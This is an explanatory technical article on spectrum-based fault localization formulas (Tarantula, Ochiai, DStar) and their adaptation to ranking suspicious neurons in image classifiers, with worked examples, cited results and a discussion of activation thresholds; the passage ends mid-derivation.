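# Spectrum-based suspiciousness scores for neurons

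## How do programmers rank suspicious statements?

Spectrum-based fault localization (SBFL) is a family of debugging techniques that rank the parts of a system (in a program, usually its statements) by comparing how often passing and failing tests involve them. A statement that runs in most of the failing tests and few of the passing ones ranks near the top, and the programmer reads the code in ranked order until the fault turns up. Software engineers developed the method for ordinary programs in the early 2000s. Since 2019, researchers have applied the same formulas to neurons or weights to look for the parts of a neural network most closely associated with its wrong answers. They also adopted a set of assumptions that make good sense for programs.

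### Tests and the four counts

A test consists of an input and the output that the program ought to produce for it. The test passes if the program produces that output and fails otherwise. While the tests run, a coverage tool records which statements each of them executes. For any one statement, every test then belongs to one of four groups, and the formulas use nothing but the sizes of these groups:

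- *as*: passing tests that run the statement
- *af*: failing tests that run the statement
- *ns*: passing tests that do not run it
- *nf*: failing tests that do not run it

In each count's name, the first letter stands for active or not active and the second for success or failure. The four counts make up the statement's hit spectrum. "Hit" means that the spectrum reflects whether a test ran the statement, but not how many times, which a count spectrum would also record. The sum *af* + *nf* is the number of failing tests and *as* + *ns* is the number of passing tests, so both sums are the same for every statement in the program.

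A suspiciousness score combines the four counts into one number, which is higher when failing tests run the statement more than passing tests do. *A Survey on Software Fault Localization*, by Wong, Gao and colleagues, lists more than thirty formulas for the score. It also gives the two observations behind the method, that code is more likely to contain a bug the more failing tests run it and less likely the more passing tests run it. The formulas differ in how much weight they give each observation.

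### Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar

Tarantula began as a visualization tool that coloured each statement on a scale from red (suspicious) to green (safe). Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, turned the colour into a score by which a programmer can sort the code:

Tarantula = failing share / (failing share + passing share)

Here the failing share is *af* / (*af* + *nf*), the fraction of failing tests that run the statement, and the passing share is *as* / (*as* + *ns*), the fraction of passing tests that run it. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.5 when the two shares are equal. Using shares instead of raw counts prevents the passing tests, which usually far outnumber the failing ones, from dominating the score.

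The Ochiai coefficient comes from biology, where researchers had used it to measure genetic similarity. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund brought it to debugging in *An Evaluation of Similarity Coefficients for Software Fault Localization*. For each statement, they recorded which tests ran it in one column and which tests failed in another, then measured how similar the two columns were.

Ochiai = *af* / √((*af* + *nf*) × (*af* + *as*))

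This is the geometric mean of the failing share and *af* / (*af* + *as*), the fraction of failures among the tests that run the statement. A statement scores 1 only if it runs in every failing test and in no passing test.

DStar is the work of Wong, Debroy and colleagues (2014), in *The DStar Method for Effective Software Fault Localization*. Wong (2017), in *Software Fault Localization*, a set of lecture slides, derives it from four intuitions. Suspicion should rise with *af*, fall with *as* and fall with *nf*. A coefficient that Kulczynski published in 1928, *af* / (*as* + *nf*), already behaves like this. The fourth intuition is that the first is the soundest, so *af* deserves extra weight. Multiplying the coefficient by 2 or by 100 would achieve nothing, because every statement's score would grow by the same factor and the order would stay as it was. Raising *af* to a power can change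 the order:

DStar = *af*² / (*as* + *nf*)

The star in the name stands for the exponent, commonly 2. Wong and colleagues found that larger exponents located faults better up to a critical value, after which the gain levelled off.

The formulas can rank the same statements differently. Suppose a program has 10 failing and 100 passing tests. Statement A runs in all 10 failing tests and 20 of the passing tests, while statement B runs in 5 of the failing tests and 3 of the passing tests.

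| Statement | *af* | *nf* | *as* | *ns* | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 97 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 3.1 |

Tarantula ranks B first, while Ochiai and DStar rank A first. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007), in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, explain why by rewriting Tarantula as 1 / (1 + *c* × *as* / *af*), where *c* is the number of failing tests divided by the number of passing tests. Since *c* is the same for all statements, only the ratio of *as* to *af* affects the order, and the five failing tests that did not run B have no other effect on its rank. Ochiai and DStar count those failures against B directly. This is correct if the program has a single fault, because B cannot have caused failures in tests that did not run it.

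### A program with one wrong line

Jones and Harrold illustrate the method with a thirteen-line program that reads three integers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and prints the middle one. The program keeps its answer in a variable *m*, but line 7 stores *y* in *m* where it should store *x*. Five of the six test inputs pass: (5, 5, 5), (1, 2, 3), (3, 2, 1), (5, 3, 4) and (3, 3, 5). The input (2, 1, 3) fails because the program prints 1 instead of 2.

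On that input, *y* is less than *z*, *x* is not less than *y*, and *x* is less than *z*, so the comparisons in lines 3, 4 and 6 lead to line 7. The input (3, 3, 5) follows the same path. The program again stores *y* instead of *x*, but both are 3, so the answer is right and the test passes.

| Line | What it does | *as* | *af* | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | stores *y* (should be *x*) | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
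| 6 | compares *x* with *z* | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | compares *x* with *y* | 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1, 2, 3, 13 | read, set a default, compare *y* with *z*, print | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 5, 8 to 12 | the branches that the failing test did not take | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For line 7 the failing share is 1/1 and the passing share is 1/5, so Tarantula gives 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83. Ochiai gives 1 / √(1 × 2) = 0.71, and DStar gives 1² / (1 + 0) = 1. All three rank the faulty line first and put the other lines in the same order. They must agree here because, with a single failing test, every statement that test runs has *af* = 1 and *nf* = 0. Only *as* can vary, and all three scores drop when *as* grows. The exponent in DStar has no effect here, since 1 to any power is 1.

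Lines 6 and 4 contain no mistake, but they score high because the program has to run them to reach line 7. A high score therefore marks a statement whose execution is associated with failure, and a programmer has to read the code to find which high-scoring statement contains the mistake.

### Why the method is reasonable for programs

The counts presuppose that a statement either runs or does not run in a given test. For source code this is a plain fact that a coverage tool can log, with no threshold for anyone to choose. (Whether a neuron's activation can play the same part is a separate question.)

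They also depend on the assumption that a faulty statement can cause a failure only if it runs. Abreu and colleagues rely on this in their experiments, provided that nothing carries over from one run to the next. If the assumption holds and the program has only one fault, a failing test rules out every statement it did not run. In the median program, the single failing test rules out six of the thirteen lines, so the scores only have to rank the other seven. A passing test is much weaker evidence, because a faulty statement may run without causing a failure. The assumption does not cover faults outside any executable block, such as one in the initial value of a global variable. Abreu and colleagues had to drop versions of their test programs with such faults because there was no execution to record.

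Finally, a correct version of the faulty statement exists, at least in principle. It makes sense to call line 7 the fault, for example, if replacing *y* with *x* there makes the program right on every input. Experiments also use a correct version to identify failed runs. Abreu and colleagues used the Siemens set, a benchmark of seven small C programs, each with one correct version and many faulty ones. They ran the correct and faulty versions on the same inputs and counted a run as failed whenever the outputs differed.

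### When a faulty statement runs and the test passes

The input (3, 3, 5) is an example of coincidental correctness, in which a faulty statement runs but the test still passes. This can happen in two ways, which Abreu and colleagues distinguish using three terms. A fault is the defect in the code, an error is a wrong internal state during a run, and a failure is a wrong output. On (3, 3, 5) the fault runs and no error arises. In other cases an error arises and then disappears. Their example is a function that sorts fractions but swaps only the numerators. Given 4/1, 2/2, 0/1, the function first produces 2/1, 4/2, 0/1, which is no longer the same set of numbers. After two more swaps it reaches the correct answer, 0/1, 2/2, 4/1.

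Coincidental correctness is common. In the Siemens programs, only 1.4% to 20.3% of the runs that executed the faulty block failed, depending on the program. Older techniques worked poorly in such cases. One of them, set union, takes the statements that a failing test ran and removes every statement that any passing test also ran. Jones and Harrold show that it returns nothing on the median program, because the passing input (3, 3, 5) runs every statement that the failing test runs. Without that input, set union would return only line 7.

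Graded scores still work with such tests. When Abreu and colleagues selected runs so that only about 1% of those executing the fault failed, the programmer could still avoid inspecting around 80% of the blocks on average. They attributed this to the large number of runs, which can compensate for ambiguous evidence. Adding failing runs never made the rankings worse, but the benefit beyond about six was marginal. Adding passing runs could improve or worsen the ranking, and worsened it when many of them executed the faulty block.

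### Ties

Lines 1, 2, 3 and 13 of the median program have the same score under every formula, and more tests would not separate them, since all four run on every input. Real programs contain long stretches of code like this. If the fault lies in such a group, its rank depends on the convention for ties. Jones and Harrold assume the programmer reaches the faulty line last, so they give each of the four lines rank 7. Abreu and colleagues use the average position, which here is 5.5. Wong reports both the best and worst ranks, 4 and 7, because an average would hide the spread. Over all the faulty versions of ten small Unix programs, a programmer following DStar would examine 1,805 statements in the best case and 5,226 in the worst.

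DStar also has no defined score for a statement that runs in every failing test and in no passing test, because *as* and *nf* are both 0 and the formula divides by zero. This would happen to line 7 if the input (3, 3, 5) were missing from the suite. Whoever implements the formula has to choose a score for this case. Infinity puts the most suspicious statement first, and zero puts it last.

### How well it works on real bugs

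The Siemens programs are short and have over a thousand tests each, but bugs in working software usually come with far fewer tests. In *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, Smytzek and Zeller (2026) measured the three formulas on 310 reproducible bugs from 20 Python projects, including Keras, Matplotlib and Scrapy. The median bug had 20 tests, one of them failing, and 1,182 executable lines to rank. They counted a line as faulty if the developers' official fix changed it.

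| Formula | Faulty line ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | Mean position in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 16.7% | 41.3% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Ochiai | 16.0% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| DStar | 11.0% | 25.4% | 33.2% | 38.6% |

The last column is the EXAM score, which is the faulty line's rank as a share of all ranked lines, so lower is better. With Tarantula or Ochiai, a programmer who reads the top ten lines has about an even chance of finding the fault. That helps in a program of a thousand lines, but it is far from identifying the exact line at fault.

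This order of the formulas is the opposite of what their inventors reported. Abreu and colleagues had found Ochiai at least as good as Tarantula on every Siemens program, and Wong and colleagues had found DStar better than 38 other techniques on 24 programs. Much of the new result may arise because so few tests fail. Only one test fails for 72% of the Python bugs, and for those bugs the three formulas must produce the same order wherever all of them are defined. DStar's poor results are therefore probably due more to how division by zero is handled than to any weakness in the idea. Smytzek and Zeller also trained a ranker on faults from other projects, using the scores and further information about each execution. It put a faulty line first for 29.0% of the bugs, compared with an average of 15.3% for the plain formulas, so the four counts omit a good deal of useful evidence.

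Repair tools based on large language models now mostly work without an explicit ranking. Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, describe these tools as finding the place to edit by searching and reading the repository. A neural network's weights are just numbers and are harder to read than source code, which is one reason a method that needs only counts is attractive for neural networks.

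### The parts of a neural network

A neural network consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from several. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds another number, its bias. It then applies an activation function to this sum, *z*, to get its output. Neurons form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixel values and the last has one neuron for each possible label. The network's answer is the label whose neuron has the largest output. The layers between the first and last are called hidden layers.

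Three activation functions matter for what follows. ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Leaky ReLU also returns a positive *z* unchanged, but multiplies a negative *z* by a small constant such as 0.01. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any *z* to a value between −1 and 1 with the same sign. For example, a neuron with inputs 0.5 and 2, weights 1 and −0.5, and bias 0.2 has *z* = 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.3. Its output is 0 with ReLU, −0.003 with leaky ReLU, and about −0.29 with tanh.

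Training starts with random weights and biases and adjusts them over many examples. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and its gradient gives, for each weight and bias, the rate at which the loss would change if that value moved slightly and the others stayed fixed. Training uses the gradient to move each value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation, with the weights fixed and the input allowed to vary, shows which pixels to brighten or darken to raise a chosen neuron's output. In the example above, a small change to either input would leave the ReLU output at 0, so its gradient is zero, whereas the leaky ReLU and tanh outputs would both change.

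## How is the ranking carried over to neurons?

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) was the first paper to apply SBFL to a neural network. Its method, also called DeepFault, replaces statements with hidden neurons and tests with labelled inputs. An input passes if the network labels it correctly and fails otherwise. A neuron is active on an input if its output exceeds a threshold, and this activation takes the place of a statement's execution.

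*DeepXplore* (2017) had already defined activation this way to measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one input in a test set activates. In its example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons at a threshold of 0, so the coverage is 0.625. DeepFault uses the same yes-or-no definition but also takes into account whether the network's answer was right.

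### The procedure

DeepFault needs a trained network and a labelled test set, and it leaves the weights as they are. It has six steps:

1. Run the network on every input in the test set. Record the output of each hidden neuron and whether the network's label is right.
2. Mark each neuron as active or inactive on each input by comparing its output with the threshold.
3. For each neuron, count the inputs in the four groups *as*, *af*, *ns* and *nf*. These counts are the neuron's hit spectrum, and they add up to the number of inputs.
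4. Put the counts into Tarantula, Ochiai or DStar to get a suspiciousness score.
5. Sort the neurons from the highest score to the lowest.
6. Return the first *k* neurons.

The formulas are the same as for programs, except that Eniser and colleagues set the exponent in DStar to 3 instead of the more common 2.

They applied the method to six image classifiers. Three read handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images, and three sort colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as dog and car. Each dataset has 10,000 test images. The most accurate MNIST network labels 96.6% of them correctly and fails on 340, while the least accurate CIFAR-10 network labels 70.1% correctly and fails on 2,990. Most of Smytzek and Zeller's Python bugs had only one failure each. With hundreds of failures, *af* and *nf* can take many values, and the choice of formula matters much more.

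### Why only hidden neurons get a score

Eniser and colleagues regard the neurons in the input layer as correct by construction. Each one only holds a piece of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, and has no weights that training could have set badly.

Their reason for leaving out the output neurons is weaker. They argue that these neurons only add up the weighted outputs of the last hidden layer and so have limited influence on the decision, but output neurons have their own weights, and a bad one can change the label directly. A better reason is that an output neuron's activity largely repeats the test result. The network labels an image "7" when the neuron for 7 has the largest output. Among images of sevens, that neuron tends to have a high output when the network is right, and the neurons for similar digits tend to when it is wrong. Ranking the output neurons would therefore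 mostly list the digits that the network confuses with 7.

### One class at a time

DeepFault ranks neurons separately for each class, because images of the same class activate similar sets of neurons. If it counted all the classes together, a neuron could score high just by responding to a difficult class.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 sevens, of which the network gets 100 wrong, and 9,000 other digits, of which it also gets 100 wrong. One neuron is active on every seven and on no other digit. Over the whole test set it has *af* = 100, *nf* = 100, *as* = 900 and *ns* = 8,900. Its failing share is 0.5 and its passing share is about 0.09, so its Tarantula score is 0.84. Among the sevens alone, the neuron is active on all the failures and all the successes, so both shares are 1 and the score drops to 0.5. The lower score is correct because the neuron's activity does not distinguish the sevens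 that the network gets wrong from those it gets right.

A network with ten classes therefore has ten rankings, and a neuron near the top of the list for threes may be far down the list for eights. Each ranking is also based on fewer failures, an average of 34 per class for the most accurate MNIST network.

### Why the method returns several neurons

A programmer reading down a ranked list can stop when they find the fault, but nobody can recognize a badly trained neuron by looking at its weights. The user of DeepFault therefore has to decide in advance how many neurons, *k*, to take. Eniser and colleagues tried values of *k* from 1 to 10 for the MNIST networks, which have 150 or 160 hidden neurons. They tried 10 to 50 for the CIFAR-10 networks, which each have 512 neurons in their fully connected hidden layers, where every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

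The goal is to find a set of neurons because a network's answer combines contributions from many neurons, so finding a single defective one would have limited value. Ochiai and DStar, however, lower a neuron's score for each failure on which it was inactive, which is justified only if there is a single fault. If a network has several badly trained neurons, one of them may be inactive on a failing input because another caused that failure, so its inactivity is not evidence that it is sound.

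The formulas score each neuron separately. If two neurons are active on the same inputs, they get the same score and may both enter the top *k*, although the second adds no information. The top *k* may therefore differ from the group of neurons that would best explain the failures together.

When neurons have equal scores, DeepFault ranks those in deeper layers (closer to the output) first. Eniser and colleagues reason that deeper layers learn more meaningful representations of the input. The first layers of an image classifier respond to simple features of the pixels, and later layers combine these into features more relevant to the label. The rule cannot separate tied neurons in the same layer. It also makes the location of the top-ranked neurons harder to interpret, because it favours deeper layers. In the MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 20 neurons each, most of the top ten were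 in layers 4 to 8 under every formula. But those layers contain 100 of the 160 neurons, so random selection would usually put most of the ten there too.

### An example with ten inputs

Suppose the network labels ten images of the same class and gets the first four wrong. One hidden neuron, A, has these outputs:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
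| Network's label | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| Output of A | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.01 | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The small negative values are typical of leaky ReLU, the activation function in all six of the networks that Eniser and colleagues studied. With a threshold of 0, A is active on three of the four failing images and two of the six passing ones. Its hit spectrum is *as* = 2, *af* = 3, *ns* = 4, *nf* = 1, and the scores are:

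- Tarantula = (3/4) / (3/4 + 2/6) = 0.69
- Ochiai = 3 / √(4 × 5) = 0.67
- DStar = 3³ / (2 + 1) = 9

If the threshold rises to 2 while the network, the images and the neuron's outputs stay the same, only image 1 activates A. The hit spectrum becomes *as* = 0, *af* = 1, *ns* = 6, *nf* = 3. Tarantula rises to 1, its maximum, while Ochiai falls to 0.5 and DStar to 0.33.

The next table adds two thresholds in between and a second neuron, B, whose output is between 3 and 5 on all ten images. B is active on every image at each of these thresholds.

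| Neuron | Threshold | *as* | *af* | *ns* | *nf* | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 9.00 |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 2.67 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 to 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 10.67 |

The Tarantula score rises, falls and rises again as the threshold increases, because each step removes either a failing or a passing image from the active group. Its score of 1 at a threshold of 2 depends on a single image. Any neuron active on at least one failing image and no passing image also scores 1, so a high threshold can produce many ties at the top of the list.

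The threshold can also change the order of the neurons. Ochiai ranks A above B at a threshold of 0 and below B at the other three. Tarantula always ranks A first. DStar always ranks B first, even though B is active on every image and so gives no information about which images will fail. This is partly due to DStar's exponent. With an exponent of 2 and a threshold of 0, A would rank first, with a score of 3 to B's 2.67.

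The method fails when the threshold is too low or too high. If it is below every output, all neurons have the same counts as B and tie. If it is above 2.6, A is never active, and Tarantula and Ochiai both require dividing 0 by 0. A ranking of neurons is therefore incomplete without the threshold used to produce it.

### Choosing the threshold

DeepFault's definition requires a predefined threshold but does not specify its value. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, criticize the choice as arbitrary. Zero is a natural candidate for ReLU and leaky ReLU, though, since both treat positive and negative values differently. Rashedi and Schupp (2025), in *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method*, use zero because it already gave them a reasonable spread of scores. They expect higher thresholds to be useful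 when most neurons are active on most inputs, as B is in the example.

A more basic problem is that DeepFault applies the same threshold to all neurons. *DeepGauge* (2018), a study of ways to measure test coverage in networks, examined five image classifiers with up to about 94,000 neurons. It found that some neurons had a high average output that varied little, while others had a low average output that varied a lot. If the threshold is even slightly too high, a neuron whose outputs are all small may never count as active. It would then have *af* = 0 and could not reach the top of the suspiciousness ranking, however closely its small variations followed the network's mistakes.

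*DeepXplore* tries to make neurons comparable by rescaling the outputs in each layer, separately for each input, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. *DeepGauge* points out that this creates another inconsistency. Suppose a neuron's output is 3 on two images and the lowest output in its layer is 0 on both. If the highest output in the layer is 10 on the first image and 4 on the second, the rescaled values are 0.3 and 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, the neuron is active only on the second image, although its output was the same on both. *DeepGauge* instead records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data and compares the neuron's new outputs with that range.

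*DeepGauge* also measured neuron coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. At every threshold, coverage was almost the same for the original test images as for sets that included adversarial ones, which are images with small changes designed to make the network fail. Activation may still contain information about failure, because coverage only records whether any input activated a neuron, so one such input has the same effect as a thousand. The hit spectrum counts the inputs that activated each neuron, separately for failures and successes, so it can reveal differences that coverage misses.

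Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, adapted DeepFault to networks that control machines. To tune the threshold, they run the system on its test suite, record the lowest and highest neuron outputs, and try several values within that range. This rules out useless thresholds, but choosing among the rest requires a way to judge which ranking is better, and for an ordinary trained network there is no known set of faulty neurons to check the rankings against.

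### What counts as a faulty neuron

Eniser and colleagues call a neuron faulty, or "undertrained", when its weights are badly calibrated, and they infer from a high score that the weights need further adjustment. Lyu and colleagues similarly call a neuron faulty when it is so badly tuned that the machine it helps to control fails. Neither definition provides a test for a neuron on its own.

The median program had a known correction, but a trained network has no single correct set of weights, because many different sets would work equally well. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs. Nobody knows in advance which neurons in an ordinary trained network are faulty, or whether any are.

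Hashemifar and colleagues note that a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug, since no network can guarantee complete accuracy. They also list known causes of failed training, including an unsuitable learning rate (the size of the steps in which training changes the weights), poor starting weights and improper training data. These causes can affect a large part of the network. A high-scoring neuron might show the damage from one of them, but adjusting that neuron would not remove the cause.

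DeepFault lists the *k* highest-scoring neurons whenever the network gets some images of a class right and some wrong, whether the network is well or poorly trained. A top-ten list is therefore not evidence that the network has ten faulty neurons. Eniser and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by altering images to raise the outputs of the top-ranked neurons and comparing the network's errors with those it made when the neurons were chosen at random.

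Even a correct list of neurons doesn't show which weights to change. Hashemifar and colleagues observe that anyone who wants to repair a network after using DeepFault needs a further step to find those weights. Each neuron in the first hidden layer of an MNIST network has 784 incoming weights, one for each pixel. In the network with 30 neurons per layer, each neuron in a later hidden layer has 30.

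### The cost of counting

Filling in the hit spectra should take little computation. Running the network once on each image produces the outputs of all the neurons. Each neuron then needs one comparison with the threshold and one addition to a counter per image. In the MNIST network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons, processing one image takes 27,420 multiplications, one for each weight, but only 150 comparisons with the threshold. The counts take little memory, at four whole numbers per neuron, and the formulas run only once, after the last image.

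Counting can take most of the running time, depending on how the program does it. DeepFault processes neurons one at a time. Rashedi and Schupp rewrote this step to process a whole layer at once. For each image, they form a vector with one entry per neuron in the layer, 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. If the network mislabels the image, they add this vector to a running total for *af* and its opposite, with the zeros and ones swapped, to the total for *nf*. If the label is right, they add the vector to *as* and its opposite to *ns*. For example, if a layer has three neurons and only the first and third are active on a misclassified image, *af* grows by (1, 0, 1) and *nf* by (0, 1, 0).

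Graphics processors and machine learning libraries are built for operations like these. With *n* neurons in the layer and *p* processing units, the time for each image becomes proportional to *n*/*p* instead of *n*. The program needs some extra memory because it has to hold entire vectors while it combines them.

Rashedi and Schupp timed the counting on 1,280 images, in 20 batches of 64, for two networks they had trained on MNIST. They compared their program with the original DeepFault code and with a version of that code they had updated to run on a newer release of the machine learning library TensorFlow.

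| Program | 8 layers of 20 neurons | 10 layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFault, original code | 3.72 s | 27.09 s |
| DeepFault, newer TensorFlow | 4.82 s | 22.02 s |
| Rashedi and Schupp | 0.26 s | 0.25 s |

Their program is about 14 times as fast as the original code on the small network and 108 times as fast on the large one, but it counts for the neurons of only one layer, while both versions of DeepFault count for every neuron. Dividing the original code's times by the number of layers gives 0.47 and 2.7 seconds per layer, which makes the new program only about 2 and 11 times as fast. This probably overcorrects, because the new program took no longer for a layer of 100 neurons than for a layer of 20, so most of its quarter of a second is likely to be fixed overhead that additional layers would share. Rashedi and Schupp also wrote their program in a different library, PyTorch,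 which may explain some of the difference.

If only one layer is ranked, the user has to choose it before seeing any scores, and all of the top-ranked neurons come from it. This suited Rashedi and Schupp, who wanted to produce misleading images quickly and also counted only images of one target class. An engineer looking for badly trained neurons anywhere in a network would have to repeat the count for each hidden layer and merge the results into one ranking.

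## Does a neuron's activation mean what a statement's execution means?

Literal execution cannot rank neurons, because a network computes every neuron on every input. *DeepXplore* reports that ten random test inputs ran all the Python code of each of fifteen networks but activated only 0.3% to 33.1% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. If a hit meant that the network computed the neuron, *ns* and *nf* would be 0 for every neuron, and every Tarantula score would be 0.5. Activation can produce a ranking because it varies from input to input. Whether it supports the same conclusions as execution depends on what an inactive neuron does.

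### What an inactive neuron contributes

The analogy is closest in a ReLU network with a threshold of 0. A programmer could write each neuron as a branch that passes on the sum *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An active neuron is one that took the first branch. An inactive neuron outputs 0, so it adds nothing to the next layer. *DeepXplore* justifies the analogy this way, arguing that although networks have no explicit branches, a neuron has less influence on later neurons as its output falls, and none at zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also treats neuron coverage as a variant of statement coverage, designed primarily for ReLU networks but easy to adapt to others.

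SBFL relies on the rule that a faulty statement can cause a failure only if it runs. In a ReLU network, the same rule holds for a neuron's outgoing weights. If the neuron outputs 0, an outgoing weight could be 5 or −500 and the network's output would be the same. So if the network fails on an input that leaves the neuron inactive, those weights did not cause that failure.

An inactive neuron's incoming weights or bias can still be at fault. The network uses them to compute *z* before the branch, on every input, and they may be the reason the neuron is inactive. Eniser and colleagues do not separate incoming from outgoing weights when they call a neuron's weights badly calibrated, so the rule covers only some of the faults they are looking for.

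With other activation functions, the rule fails for outgoing weights too. All of the DeepFault networks use leaky ReLU with a constant of 0.01. If *z* is −50, the neuron outputs −0.5, and with an outgoing weight of 2 it adds −1 to the next neuron's sum. An active neuron with an output of 0.3 and an outgoing weight of 1 adds only 0.3. Such cases should be unusual, since leaky ReLU passes on only a hundredth of a negative sum, so zero is still a sensible threshold. Zero has no such justification with tanh, because an output of −0.9 affects the next layer as strongly as an output of 0.9.

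A positive threshold causes a similar problem even with ordinary ReLU. At a threshold of 0.5, a neuron that outputs 0.4 counts as inactive, although the next layer still receives the 0.4. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) calls it inaccurate to compare neurons to statements, partly because a neuron that counts as inactive can still affect the prediction.

### Failures caused by inactivity

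A neuron can also cause an error by being inactive when it should be active. Suppose a neuron responds to the horizontal bar at the top of a 7, but its bias is too low, so it stays inactive when the bar is faint, and the network tends to label those sevens as ones. Of 1,000 sevens, the network gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The neuron is active on 880 of the successes and 10 of the failures.

The network mislabels 90 of the 110 sevens on which the neuron is inactive, and only 10 of the 890 on which it is active. The neuron's inactivity therefore predicts failure very well, and the remedy is to raise its bias. But the 90 failures count toward *nf*, so the neuron's Tarantula score is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.98) = 0.09, which would put it near the bottom of the list.

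A program can fail in a similar way when a wrong condition makes it skip a statement it needs. But the condition is also a statement, and it runs in the failing test, so it can get a high score. A neuron has no separate condition to score, because the same weights and bias determine both whether it is active and how large its output is.

Checking the bottom of the list as well as the top would reveal such neurons, but also many neurons that work correctly. A neuron that correctly responds to clearly drawn sevens is active on most successes and inactive on many failures, because the network tends to fail on badly drawn sevens. Its four counts could be identical to those of the neuron with the low bias.

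### How much the threshold leaves out

A coverage tool records whether a statement executed, but a neuron's output is continuous, so a threshold has to divide it into active and inactive. With a threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0.51 and 50 both count as active, while an output of 0.49 counts as inactive.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly the choice affects the result. They took six networks that classify images and two that steer a car, rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1, and then measured the share of neurons that the original test images activated.

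| Threshold | Average of the eight networks | DenseNet121, an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| 0.2 | 22.8% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

These are coverage figures, so a neuron counts as covered if any image in the set activated it. In a hit spectrum, the last row would mean that nearly all neurons have *as* = 0 and *af* = 0, so the ranking would include only the few neurons with the largest outputs in their layers. At a threshold of 0, many neurons may be active on almost every image and get nearly equal scores.

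### Identical networks with different rankings

The scores can also differ between two networks that give the same output on every input. The two derivations below are based on the definitions of the activation functions and the hit spectrum, not on experiments.

**Rescaling a ReLU neuron.** Let a neuron's output be *o* = ReLU(*z*). Choose any positive number *c*.

1. Multiply all the incoming weights and the bias by *c*. The sum becomes *cz*.
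2. Since *c* is positive, ReLU(*cz*) = *c* × ReLU(*z*). The output becomes *co*.
3. Divide each outgoing weight *v* by *c*. The next layer receives (*v*/*c*) × *co* = *vo*, as before.

The network therefore computes the same function. With a threshold *t*, however, the neuron is now active when *co* > *t*, which means *o* > *t*/*c*. Rescaling the neuron has the same effect on its spectrum as changing its threshold to *t*/*c*. The counts stay the same if *t* is 0 but can change if *t* is positive.

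The derivation also holds for leaky ReLU, so it applies to neuron A in the earlier ten-image example. Every row below uses a threshold of 0.5.

| *c* | A is active when its original output exceeds | *as* | *af* | *ns* | *nf* | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1.00 |

Each neuron can have its own *c*, so rescaling can change how the neurons rank. If a neuron has its highest output on a failing image, a suitably small *c* will leave only that image above the threshold and raise the neuron's Tarantula score to 1. A ranking with a positive threshold therefore depends partly on the scale each neuron happened to have after training.

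Two simple ways to avoid this are to use a threshold of 0 and to set each neuron's threshold at a fixed fraction of its own output range, which scales with the neuron. Rescaling the outputs by layer, as in *DeepXplore*, is not enough, because if only one neuron in the layer changes scale, its position relative to the others changes too.

**Flipping a tanh neuron.** The tanh function is symmetric: tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*).

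1. Reverse the signs of all the incoming weights and the bias. The sum becomes −*z*, and the output changes from *o* to −*o*.
2. Reverse the signs of all the outgoing weights. The next layer receives (−*v*) × (−*o*) = *vo*, as before.

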